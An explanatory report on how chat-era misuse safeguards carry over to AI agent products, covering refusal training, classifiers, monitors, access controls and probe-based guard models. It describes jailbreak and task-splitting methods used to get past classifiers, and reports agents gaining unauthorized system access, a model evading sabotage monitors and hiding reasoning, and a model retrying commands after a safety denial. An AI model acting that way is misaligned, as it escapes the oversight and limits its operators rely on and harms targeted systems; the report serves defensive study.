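# Which chat-era misuse defences are still used in AI agent products, and whether they earn their place

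## What protected chatbots from misuse, and what changed when models became agents?

Misuse safeguards are the measures developers take to stop people from using language models to cause harm. Most people first encountered these models, which are programs that generate text, as chatbots that answer a user's typed messages. Between 2022 and 2024, developers settled on a fairly standard set of safeguards for chatbots. The same kind of model now also runs as an agent, which carries out a task over many steps by calling tools such as a web browser, an email account or a shell (a text interface for giving a computer commands). Developers kept the chatbot safeguards in their agent products. Some may help prevent misuse there, and others may remain only because nobody had a reason to remove them. Telling them apart requires some idea of what each was meant to do.

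### Four defences for one message and one answer

In single-turn chat, the whole event is one user message and one answer, and any harm that follows has to pass through those two texts. If a chatbot explains how to forge a prescription, a person must still read the answer and act on it. This made the defender's job narrow, though not necessarily easy, because a defender could judge the message and answer as a pair and block one or the other.

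Refusal training builds protection into the model by training it to decline harmful requests. Someone who asks for a threatening letter to a neighbour, for example, gets a short apology instead. The method reached the general public with ChatGPT in 2022. According to OpenAI (2022), human trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and then ranked alternative answers. OpenAI used the rankings to build a reward model, which scored answers so that further training would favour the ones people preferred. OpenAI conceded in the same post that ChatGPT would "sometimes respond to harmful instructions".

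OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* defines refusal training as teaching a model to either comply fully or refuse, based on the prompt. This works for obviously harmful requests but handles dual-use ones badly, where the same information can serve legitimate or harmful ends. OpenAI's example is a question about the energy needed to ignite a firework display, which a pyrotechnician, a school pupil or a bomb-maker might ask. Its refusal-trained model o3 treated a detailed version of the question as innocent and supplied battery types, wire gauge and current. For GPT-5, in 2025, OpenAI switched to safe completion, which scores the answer rather than the request. Training penalises unsafe answers, more heavily for worse violations, and rewards safe ones for being helpful. GPT-5 withheld the numbers for the firing circuit and offered a checklist of specifications to request from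 the manufacturer.

A classifier is usually a separate, smaller automated system that labels text as allowed or not. A chatbot can have one for the user's message and another for the answer. If a user pastes in a death threat to a colleague and asks the chatbot to sharpen it, the input classifier can flag the message before the model starts to answer. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, a flag in ordinary ChatGPT use typically leads to a warning or a blocked answer, and to a ban only in a very limited set of cases.

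Filtering text with classifiers is older than chatbots. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) places OpenAI's classifier in the same line of work as toxic-comment filters and the moderation systems of YouTube and Reddit. That year OpenAI gave outside developers free access to its classifiers through the Moderation endpoint, which assesses whether a text is sexual, hateful or violent, or promotes self-harm (*New and improved content moderation tooling*). ChatGPT launched with this check in place. Meta's Llama Guard (2023) and Google's ShieldGemma (2024) followed as models that anyone could download and run.

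Some kinds of harmful prompt are rare, which makes them hard to filter without many false alarms. Only 0.04% of the user prompts that Markov and colleagues sampled involved self-harm. At that rate, a classifier that caught every such prompt but wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones would produce about 25 false alarms for each real case. Earlier versions of their model also labelled the bare phrase "black women." hateful with high confidence.

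Refusal policies and classifiers both need a list of what counts as harm, called a harm taxonomy. Markov and colleagues used five categories (sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment) and graded severity within some of them. Under hateful content, a neutral mention of a group is fine, a derogatory stereotype is not, and a call for violence against the group falls into the most severe class. They acknowledged that the list can misclassify text when context matters. "I will kill you" counts as violence under their rules, although it might bother nobody in a novel. From 2022 onwards, such lists spread with the classifiers and grew longer. By January 2025, OpenAI's standard refusal test for ChatGPT had twelve categories, including extremist propaganda, regulated advice and sensitive personal data. These categories appear in OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the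 safety report on an agent that operates a web browser for its user.

Since each of these parts lets some things through, developers stack them so that one may catch what another misses. Security engineers call this defence in depth. ChatGPT launched with two layers, the trained refusals and the Moderation check. By August 2025, Anthropic's safeguards for its Claude models included usage policy, training, testing before release, real-time classifiers and monitoring across many interactions (*Building safeguards for Claude*, 2025). If a user asks for help with a spam run, the model may decline. If it does not, a classifier can detect the attempt and steer the answer by adding instructions to the system prompt, the standing text ahead of the conversation. If the user keeps trying, Anthropic can warn them or close the account.

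### An agent session, step by step

An agent replaces the single exchange with a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how this works in Codex CLI, the OpenAI coding agent that runs on a programmer's own computer. In its example, the user asks only for an architecture diagram for the project's README, the file that introduces the software to its readers.

Before the model receives that request, the program around it, called the harness, assembles a long prompt. It includes general instructions and a list of the tools the model may call: a shell, a planning tool, web search and, in Bolin's example, a weather service that the user has added. The harness then adds a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, any standing instructions from the user, and the name of the working folder. The user's one-sentence request comes last. The sandbox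 described in the permissions note, a set of limits on file and network access, applies only to Codex's own shell tool, so outside tools like the weather service have to enforce their own limits.

The model then generates either a final message or a tool call, in this case a shell command that prints the README. The harness runs the command, appends the file's contents to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model, which may call another tool. One turn can include hundreds of such calls. It ends when the model produces an ordinary message, here saying that it has added the diagram. When the user replies, the next turn starts with everything so far in the prompt. If the record outgrows the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can take in at once, Codex replaces it with a condensed version and continues.

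The trajectory is the full record of messages, tool calls, results and actions, and the closing message is a small part of it. As Bolin points out, a coding agent's main output is often the code it writes or edits on the machine.

### Where the assumptions of chat stop holding

Chat safeguards look for harm in the wording. *Safety Sentry* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) describes guards of the Llama Guard type as "treating safety as a property of text in isolation", but an agent's actions often can't be judged that way. The same command to delete a folder can be housekeeping on one's own computer and sabotage on a former employer's. OpenAI's policy for Operator rated tasks and actions partly by how easily someone could reverse the result, a question that hardly arises for a paragraph of text. One of OpenAI's test requests, to order a regulated chemical to a home address, contains no dangerous information,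 but the delivery would be dangerous.

Agents also take in text from more sources. In chat, nearly everything the model receives comes from the user, so an input classifier could treat hateful or violent text as evidence about the person typing. An agent also reads web pages, emails, source code and the output of commands. In Codex, a file's contents are added to the same growing prompt as the user's request. Hateful or violent input is therefore much weaker evidence about an agent's user. For example, a volunteer who uses an agent to clear abuse from a forum's moderation queue will feed it hundreds of vile messages with good intentions. Text from third parties can also contain instructions, which is a separate threat.

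Every tool call in Codex leads to another request to the model's server, and each request carries the session's history, so a check that reads the whole request has a lot of context. But that history doesn't carry over between sessions, or between agents working in parallel, unless someone builds a system to share it.

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to attack roughly 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group's software split the attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a system or checking whether a stolen password worked, and passed them to separate Claude agents. Each job looked legitimate on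 its own. The operators also posed as employees of security firms running defensive tests. Sessions spanned several days, with peaks of several operations per second, and Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work by itself. According to Anthropic, the model also took in far more data than it put out as text, because much of the job was sorting stolen information. This left an output classifier with relatively little text to check.

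Anthropic says the attack was eventually detected because it was sustained. The signal was therefore in the accumulated activity, and a check on any single request would probably have missed it. These are Anthropic's estimates about its own product, and no outside party has the logs to confirm them.

A year later, the pattern looks less exceptional. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the cyber cases, AI directly executed or orchestrated the work, while people chose the targets and reviewed the output. Anthropic picked the cases because they were notable and novel, so they don't show what share of all misuse runs through agents. Much of it may still be people asking a chatbot for something they should not have.

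### Misuse, prompt injection and unauthorized action

OpenAI sorted Operator's risks by which party is "misaligned", meaning at odds with what it ought to be doing. A misaligned user might ask the agent to buy something illegal. A misaligned model might email the wrong person, as happened when OpenAI ran an unprotected version on 100 everyday tasks and counted 13 errors. A misaligned website might contain text instructing the agent to do something its user doesn't want.

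These are usually called misuse, unauthorized action and prompt injection. In misuse, a user deliberately gets a model to help cause harm. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in content the agent reads, to redirect it against its user's wishes. In unauthorized action, the model does something on its own without permission. Such actions can go beyond minor mistakes. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems.

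People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) complained that he kept seeing the term "prompt injection" from people who were "actually talking about 'jailbreaking'". Jailbreaking means prompting a model in a way that gets past its safeguards, and the person doing it is normally the user.

Which safeguard can help depends on whether the harm comes from a model mistake, misuse or prompt injection. Operator asks its user to confirm before it sends an email or completes a purchase, and OpenAI estimates that confirmations cut the risk from model mistakes by roughly 90%. Confirmations do almost nothing against misuse, because the person who clicks "yes" is the one who wants the harm. They can help against prompt injection, where the user is the victim and would generally be glad to be asked. One attack can involve both, as when a hacker misuses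 a model to carry out prompt injection against someone else's AI deployment, which Anthropic mentions among the methods of opportunistic hackers.

The subject here is misuse. The other two matter where a safeguard against them also helps prevent misuse, or where people credit a misuse safeguard with stopping them.

### Three grades of "retained"

Whether agent products have retained a chat-era part depends on how much of the part has to survive. Three grades cover most cases.

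A part is *kept as it was* if it still checks the same kind of text, gives the same kind of verdict and catches the harm it was built to catch. For example, a user can ask a browser agent for a threatening letter just as they would ask a chatbot. OpenAI held Operator to the same refusal standard as ChatGPT for harmful conversation, and tested it on the same questions.

A part is *kept but changed* if it does the same job with different inputs or a different response. Refusal training in the next version of Operator is an example. When OpenAI rebuilt the product on o3, it kept o3's existing safety training and added examples that teach the model to refuse harmful agentic tasks. Refusal training therefore gets two grades within this product, one for requests for text and one for requests for actions. A classifier that checks tool calls as well as messages would also count as kept but changed.

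A part is *kept in name only* if the product's documentation still lists it but it no longer does its original job, either because a different mechanism now goes by the same name or because the old one checks a place where the harm no longer appears. For example, an output filter on a coding agent might read only the closing message of each turn. In Bolin's session, it would receive one sentence about a diagram, and that sentence would be much the same if the earlier commands had copied out the user's customer database.

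## What layers do agent products run today?

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish lists of the safeguards around their most capable models, and both lists would look familiar to someone who worked on chatbots in 2024. The layers have changed mostly in what they read, which subjects they cover and which customers they apply to.

### Anthropic's layers for Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and names four layers of protection for it: classifiers, access controls, model safety training and offline monitoring. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model runs in the chat product Claude.ai, in the agent products Claude Code and Claude Cowork (which does office work), and on the platform where outside developers build their own products. Anthropic gives one list for the model rather than one for each product, so as far as Anthropic's posts show, a person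 who asks for ransomware in Claude Code meets the same four layers as a person who asks in the chat window.

Model safety training is refusal training under another name, and Anthropic's brief description of it would have been a fair one in 2022 too.

The classifiers also run where they did in chatbots, checking both the user's requests and the model's output during an interaction, but they cover more specialised subjects than a chatbot's moderation filter does. Anthropic gives the most detail on its cybersecurity classifiers, which sort activity into four groups, from prohibited work such as ransomware to benign work such as debugging. A separate classifier covers biology, and content it flags goes to a less capable model, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

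The cybersecurity classifiers don't cover fraud, captcha solving, web scraping or automated purchasing, although a browser agent could be useful for any of them. Anthropic says that separate classifiers block some of these activities and that it doesn't consider others harmful, but it doesn't say which activities belong to each group.

Access controls are the layer that draws least on chat-era defences. Moderation filters in 2022 classified text and took little account of who had typed it. Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gives it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Everyone else gets Fable 5, which blocks penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) as well as actual break-ins. Anthropic expects to keep blocking such work "until we have better controls to limit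 access to known good actors".

Offline monitoring means searching past activity for patterns of misuse, so someone has to store that activity. Some business customers have zero-data-retention agreements, under which Anthropic keeps no copy of their prompts and answers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reports that the older safeguards for these customers screened one request at a time. In November 2026 Anthropic began a public beta that adds automated monitoring across requests, using records that stay in the customer's own cloud storage. The beta covers Anthropic's platform, Amazon's cloud and Google's cloud, with Microsoft Foundry to follow. Two companies could therefore run the same agent on the same model and not both have this layer.

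Any list of these layers goes out of date quickly. Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government imposed export controls on it because Amazon researchers had found a way round its safeguards. Anthropic suspended the model, trained an additional classifier and brought the model back on 1 July. In late November it postponed its next frontier model by six weeks to develop new protections (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

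### OpenAI's layers for GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was the first model OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity. The rating means that, with the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists three layers against misuse: refusals trained into the model, system-level classifiers, and offline detection combined with "threat disruption", or action against the accounts involved.

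OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two changes to the refusal layer. First, OpenAI now trains the model in simulated agent environments built from real cybersecurity traffic, so that it learns to act safely as well as answer safely. Second, OpenAI trained a stricter refusal boundary into Astra, which it can switch on for accounts it considers risky. The model then declines most of the dual-use security work it would normally do. Astra's refusals therefore depend partly on the account's history, whereas a chatbot's were meant to be the same for everyone.

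The classifier layer scans all conversations in two steps. A fast classifier checks whether the content falls into either of the two domains the system covers, which are cybersecurity and biology and chemistry. If it does, a slower reasoning model judges whether to block the response. Some of the classifiers read the model's internal activations. For older chat categories such as hate and extremism, the card includes tests of the model's own behaviour, which OpenAI runs with the system-level safeguards switched off.

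The offline layer reviews accounts. OpenAI says it is concerned about harmful work split across sessions, accounts, products and tools. An account that crosses a risk threshold may get a deeper automated review and sometimes a human one, with consequences ranging from extra monitoring to a ban. A business that uses OpenAI's API can attach an identifier to each end user's traffic, so OpenAI can act against one customer of a travel-booking agent, for example, without cutting off the whole service.

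The system card also describes a trusted access programme similar to Anthropic's. OpenAI vets security professionals and gives them a setting called Daybreak Blue, which relaxes the safeguards for authorised defensive work, so what an OpenAI agent refuses depends on whose account it is running on. On OpenAI's test of writing code that proves a software flaw is exploitable, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks with ordinary access and 92% with Daybreak Blue.

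In late September OpenAI used the same safeguards in a more ambitious agent, the "dot", an always-on assistant with its own cloud computer and browser. A dot handles recurring work, follows up by email, text message and Slack, and often delegates to other agents. When OpenAI compared the misuse safeguards in dots and Codex, they blocked 92% of exploit development and simulated-attack requests in both. For high-risk cyber activity, they blocked 87.5% in dots and 85% in the baseline configuration. The safeguards therefore performed about as well in both agent programs. But OpenAI ran both agents on the same set of test tasks, so the comparison doesn't show whether the safeguards work as well on a dot that has been running for a week as they do on a short chat.

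### Misalignment monitoring

With Astra, OpenAI also introduced a live monitor that resembles a misuse classifier but targets misaligned actions by the model itself. OpenAI describes it as a system of classifiers that check the model's reasoning and actions and stop activity that looks unauthorised.

OpenAI first built a monitor for its own staff's agents. It reviewed a session's whole trajectory as it unfolded, looking for signs that the model was getting round a restriction, and could pause the session and alert the user. Later, in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test compromised the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company. OpenAI then tightened its internal controls and built a version of the monitor for customers.

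In the customer version, the monitor reads the agent's chain of thought (the working that the model writes out before it acts), its actions and the messages in the conversation. It checks for problems such as moving sensitive data without authorisation or making destructive changes that nobody requested. OpenAI acknowledges that a harmful action can go through before the monitor steps in, because the agent doesn't wait for approval. If the monitor detects something serious, it can pause or end the conversation. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to inspect what happened and let the work resume, but a task running through the developer interface stops.

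The monitor is meant to catch an agent that departs from its user's wishes, such as one that a shop owner asks to remove duplicate entries from a customer list and that decides to delete last year's list as well. It is little help when a thief who has stolen the shop's password asks the agent to delete everything, because the agent is then doing exactly what its user wants. The misuse safeguards are responsible for catching that request.

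The two overlap somewhat in cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's threat model, an attack on a live outside target is unauthorised unless a *trusted* user has explicitly approved it. An ordinary user's approval would presumably not be enough, so the monitor might stop some deliberate misuse. OpenAI doesn't report how often that happens, so it would be a mistake to credit the monitor with much protection against misuse yet.

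The monitor runs in Codex, ChatGPT and the Responses API, OpenAI's newer interface for developers. Some requests there carry no lasting identifier, so the monitor can send an alert about them but can't join them into one trajectory or pause the conversation. OpenAI excludes its Chat Completions API because Astra can't reason and use tools there at the same time. An agent that calls tools there without reasoning would therefore seem to go unmonitored, although OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the monitoring as covering "all tool-using inference".

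The same overview mentions a "significant compute cost" for this safeguard. OpenAI had to choose to accept that cost, which counts against the idea that agent safeguards are all leftovers from chat.

Its weak point is the chain of thought. OpenAI found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to put anything incriminating in it. When testers told Astra to carry out sabotage without being caught, it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors. A monitor tuned to the test environment and given the full trajectory missed almost nothing, but the production monitor did less well. Astra sometimes managed to keep its behaviour below the priority level that alerts OpenAI's security team.

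Codex has another check of this type, called Auto-review, which acts before a command runs, unlike the misalignment monitor. When the agent tries to run certain commands outside its sandbox, a second model judges them. If it finds a command unsafe, it blocks it and tells the agent not to try anything similar. In a test that started just after such a denial, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the decision in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying nearly the same command, and Astra never did. OpenAI tested Auto-review for dots on problems such as unapproved spending and leaking private data, so it too mainly protects the user.

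### Google and Meta

Google and Meta have both kept the chat-style filter and offered it as a component that other companies can add to their products. In 2025, Google Cloud's Model Armor screened prompts and responses for jailbreaks, injected instructions, sensitive data, malicious links, and content such as hate speech and harassment. It could be used with an agent as easily as with a chatbot, but the customer had to set it up.

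Meta continued Llama Guard, its downloadable classifier for chat, and in 2025 released LlamaFirewall for agents. LlamaFirewall had three parts: a small classifier for jailbreaks and injected instructions, a model that checked the agent's reasoning for signs of hijacking, and a scanner for insecure code. Only the jailbreak detection dealt directly with malicious users. Developers could also choose to run Llama Guard separately alongside LlamaFirewall.

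### What companies building their own agents are offered

A company that builds an agent on someone else's model can add checks at four points: the user's message, the tool call before it runs, the tool's response before the model reads it, and the final answer. Chatbot filters already checked the user's message and the final answer, while the other two checks exist only because agents use tools.

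The agent toolkits of 2025 started with checks in the same places as chat products, on input and output. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a code library for building agents, came with guardrails for both. When several agents worked in a chain, the input guardrail ran only for the first agent and the output guardrail only for the one that gave the final answer. Developers had to write the checks themselves, so none ran by default. Guardrails on tool calls came later.

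Microsoft turned on filters by default for models that customers deployed through its Azure OpenAI service. The filters checked both prompts and answers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Microsoft Foundry later added checks on tool calls and tool responses as a preview. Customers using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails had to create a guardrail and then attach it. Vendors revise these settings often, so anyone choosing a platform should look up the current ones.

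Red Hat, which sells software for running applications on company servers, published a six-layer stack for agents in May 2026. It complained that agents had changed the stakes but guardrails had mostly stayed the same. Four of the layers protect the infrastructure: a hardened platform, a throwaway virtual machine for each agent, limits on what each program inside may do, and a verifiable identity for every agent. Another layer is testing, in which Red Hat attacks its own agent with more than 120 types of probe.

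The remaining layer, "guard the conversation", contains the chat-era parts. Guardrail software sits between the user and the model, intercepting injected instructions and filtering unsafe answers. A separate gateway for tool calls checks the agent's credentials, limits the rate of calls and can block whole types of call. If the gateway has no route for the shell tool, the agent can't use the shell, however someone words the request.

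When Red Hat published the post, the conversation guardrails were generally available and the gateway was a technology preview. A cautious company that buys only finished products would have got the guardrails first. Red Hat is describing products it sells, and not every buyer will run all six layers.

Red Hat tells readers to assume that the agent will be compromised, through an injected instruction, a malicious tool or some unforeseen behaviour. It hardly considers a user who intends harm. That may be sensible for an agent used only by a company's own staff, but for one that serves the public, it leaves defence against misuse mostly to the conversation guardrails and whatever safeguards the model's developer has built in.

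### The inventory

The table grades each layer by how much of the chat-era version survives. "New" marks a layer with no real counterpart in the standard chatbot safeguards. The grades are based on what the companies have published, and entries marked 2025 describe the products as they were that year.

| Component | Product | Where it attaches | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model safety training | Claude Fable 5, including Claude Code and Cowork | Inside the model | Kept; public description too thin to show whether it changed |
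| Trained refusals with an adjustable boundary | GPT-6 Astra, including Codex and dots | Inside the model | Kept but changed |
| Cybersecurity and biology classifiers | Claude Fable 5 | Requests and outputs, during the interaction | Kept but changed |
| Two-step misuse monitor | GPT-6 Astra, including Codex and dots | Prompts, responses and internal activations | Kept but changed |
| Offline monitoring and account enforcement | Claude Fable 5, GPT-6 Astra | Activity across requests or accounts | Kept but changed |
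| Restricted access to stronger capabilities | Claude Mythos 5, OpenAI's Daybreak Blue | The customer's account | New |
| Misalignment monitor | GPT-6 Astra in ChatGPT, Codex and the Responses API | Reasoning, actions and messages | New; classifier form, different threat |
| Auto-review | Codex, dots | Commands that leave the sandbox, before they run | New; classifier form, different threat |
| Input and output guardrails | OpenAI Agents SDK (2025) | First input and final answer; off until the developer adds them | Kept as it was |
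| Content filters | Azure OpenAI (2025) | Prompt and answer; on by default | Kept as it was |
| Conversation guardrails | Red Hat AI | Between user and model | Kept as it was for text; in name only for harm done through tools |
| Tool gateway | Red Hat AI | Tool calls | New; ordinary access control |

The developers of the largest models have mostly changed the chat-era defences they kept. The unchanged ones are mainly in toolkits, where a vendor has to supply something general and can't know what the customer's agent will do. Red Hat's conversation guardrails get a split grade because they sit between the user and the model, and data that the agent moves through a tool may never pass through them.

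### What the documents leave out

Outsiders can find out that a layer exists, but rarely how much it catches. OpenAI says that the safeguards chapter of its system card is a public summary of an internal report, and that the full report contains details that could help attackers. That is a fair reason to withhold some of the report, but outsiders then have to trust OpenAI's judgment, based on that report, that the safeguards were good enough for release.

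Published figures tend to be narrow. Anthropic says its new classifier blocks one technique, reported by Amazon, in over 99% of cases, but Anthropic had trained the classifier to stop that technique. It also says that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", but its post gives no numbers from those tests.

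SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, tested Astra, and OpenAI published the results. The safeguarded version refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. SecureBio counted outright blocks and evasive answers together, so we can't tell how much of the result came from the model's training and how much from the classifiers around it.

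Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that most of the remaining testing stays inside the companies. She also describes a November 2026 Anthropic paper, which argued that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real use. That criticism applies more strongly to agents, as the 2025 espionage campaign showed.

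Test scores don't measure the catch rate in real use either. OpenAI builds many of its tests from cases its earlier models handled badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. To judge one layer, an outsider would need to know how many real attempts it stopped that every other layer would have let through, and neither company's published figures include that number.

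## How do input and output classifiers work when the model is an agent?

The classifiers in today's agent products descend from guard models that developers built for chat. A guard model is a language model trained or prompted to act as a safety classifier for another model. Research from Meta, Anthropic and Google shows how the design developed between 2023 and 2026. Most changes came about because people found ways past an earlier version or because it cost too much to run. Agents then raised the problem of which text a classifier should read.

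### Llama Guard

Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) built Llama Guard to check chat assistants better than the moderation tools of the time, which each enforced a fixed policy and did not distinguish between risks in a user's request and risks in an assistant's reply. Llama Guard is a version of Meta's seven-billion-parameter language model Llama 2, and it reads its policy as part of its input.

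Each call to Llama Guard includes a numbered list of harm categories with a description of what is and isn't acceptable under each, an instruction to classify either the user's messages or the assistant's, the conversation, and the reply format, in that order. Llama Guard replies "safe" or "unsafe" and, if the text is unsafe, lists the categories it violates. In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. Llama Guard classifies the question as safe but the answer as unsafe, under the criminal planning category.

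The verdict is a single token, one of the small units a model divides text into. Before choosing it, the model assigns a probability to every possible token. A developer can therefore use the probability of "unsafe" as a score between 0 and 1, and set the score at which the product intervenes.

Meta's red team, which attacks its models to find weaknesses, labelled 13,997 prompts and responses by hand. Three quarters went into training and the rest into testing. To train Llama Guard to use the list of categories it was given instead of a memorised one, Inan and colleagues sometimes removed the category that a text violated and changed the label to "safe". For example, a recipe for an illegal drug is acceptable under a policy that doesn't mention drugs. Developers could then give Llama Guard their own policy without necessarily retraining it.

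Llama Guard was trained on sequences of up to 4,096 tokens, or roughly 3,000 English words. Most chats fit within that limit, but a coding agent can exceed it by opening a few files.

### A constitution and a running score

Hand labelling is slow, and particularly awkward for subjects like chemical weapons, where somebody has to write the dangerous examples. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) had a language model write the examples instead, following a written set of rules. They wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that get past a model's safeguards on most questions in a field. They reasoned that someone without training who wanted to make a chemical weapon would need reliable, detailed answers at many steps, so a jailbreak that worked only once would be of limited use.

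The rules, which Anthropic calls a constitution, describe forbidden and permitted content in ordinary language. The version for chemical weapons, for example, forbids content on acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals but permits explanations of high-school chemistry and the properties of household products. Listing permitted content teaches the classifier not to flag harmless subjects that are close to forbidden ones.

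Anthropic then gave the constitution to a "helpful-only" model, one not trained to avoid harm. That model wrote questions in every category, with both harmful and harmless answers. Anthropic also translated and paraphrased the examples and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifier would recognise the same content in different forms. It added a large pool of harmless text, collected from outside contractors instead of customer conversations. If a new threat appears, Anthropic can edit the constitution and generate a new training set.

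This process produced two classifiers. The input classifier checked the whole prompt and either allowed or blocked it. Checking the output was harder because a chatbot shows its answer as it writes it. A check run only at the end would either delay the whole answer or come after the user had read the harmful part.

The output classifier produced a new score after every token. The score estimated the chance that the finished answer would be harmful, given what the model had written so far, and if it passed a threshold the answer stopped there. The system can't undo a stop, so the highest score reached at any point determines whether an answer is stopped. Training directly on that highest score was unstable, because the classifier then learned from only one token in each example. Anthropic instead started by training on every token's own score and gradually shifted to the highest score so far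 over the first three quarters of training.

A classifier also depends on the software around it. During testing, a setup mistake let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. One participant's apparent universal jailbreak came from this delay rather than from a classifier failure.

Anthropic reported results for two different systems. To test the first, it offered prizes of up to $15,000 to anyone who could get answers to ten dangerous questions with a single jailbreak. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. But the classifiers in that test also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, which was too much for Anthropic to use them in a product.

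The second system used smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted content. In an automated test, it blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations and increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%. These figures made classifiers look practical. However, Anthropic assembled the test's jailbreak attempts itself, using techniques it had kept out of the training data, so the 95% doesn't show how the system would hold up against people working for weeks to defeat it. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledged that they had tested a chatbot with preset questions, which left open how well classifiers would do elsewhere.

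### Judging the question and the answer together

This design was weak because each classifier saw only half of the exchange. A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) described attackers who hid a request inside a long, harmless-looking text, or got the model to answer in terms that made sense only alongside the question. These methods also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one such attack and to 49% under another. The difference between the two results suggested that attackers could find methods that did less damage to the model's abilities.

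Anthropic responded with an exchange classifier. It first scores the prompt alone, then, as the main model writes, scores each new batch of tokens together with the prompt and everything written so far. It stores its processed version of the earlier text so that it doesn't have to process that text again for each batch. Llama Guard had also used the user's message when judging an answer, so Anthropic returned to an older idea and added continuous scoring.

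Anthropic counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Testers found 13 in 695,000 attempts against the separate input and output classifiers, and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, which is less than half the rate. The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run because it used a larger model to read the answers.

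Anthropic then reduced the compute needed with a cascade, in which a light classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a better classifier. The first classifier can flag exchanges readily, because a false alarm only leads to a second check. It used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade averages about 0.43 units (0.33 for the first check and 0.1 for the second), less than half of what running the better classifier on everything would take. The first stage accounts for more than three quarters of that total, so it was the obvious place to look for further savings.

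### Reading the model's internal states

An activation classifier, also called a probe, avoids most of that computation by reusing work the main model has already done. When a language model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, that represent the token in its context and affect what the model writes next. A probe uses these numbers to estimate whether the exchange is harmful, so no second model has to read the text from the beginning.

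The simplest kind is linear. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

*z* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*

Here the *x* values are the activations at one token, and training on labelled examples sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. A standard function then turns *z* into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A *z* of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a *z* of 2 gives about 0.88, and a *z* of −3 gives about 0.05. If an activation tends to be high when text concerns nerve agents, for example, training will probably give it a positive weight. The useful information is usually spread over many activations, and no single one means much.

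Cunningham and colleagues used the activations from every layer, and their probe did worse with fewer layers. They illustrate how much computation it needs with Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. For a main model with 46 layers of 4,096 activations each, the probe multiplies and adds about 188,000 numbers per token, which takes roughly 377,000 operations. A separate classifier with four billion parameters, which is small by current standards, needs about 8 billion operations per token, around 20,000 times as many.

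One odd word can easily mislead a probe that scores each token separately. Anthropic trained its probe on the average *z* over 16 tokens, and in use the probe keeps a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens. Suppose each new token counts for half of the running average. One token with a *z* of 8 in otherwise neutral text raises the average to 4, which then falls to 2 and 1 over the next two tokens. Five such tokens in a row raise it to 7.75. A threshold of 6 would therefore flag the passage but not the single word.

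The labels also made training difficult, because each example has one label for the whole exchange and a harmful exchange often begins innocently. If two conversations open with the same harmless question and only one turns dangerous, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a score of 0.5 throughout the opening. Anthropic changed the training to give the most weight to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm. The probe can then rate the opening as harmless without a penalty, but it is penalised heavily for a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless conversation.

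On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human attacks, the probe alone did nearly as well as Anthropic's separate classifier, which was built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe also made different mistakes. The separate classifiers ranked suspicious exchanges more like each other than like the probe, so combining the two types helped more than combining two of the same type. In the final system, a probe scores every exchange and passes those above a threshold to a classifier built from Haiku 4.5, which reads the text. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

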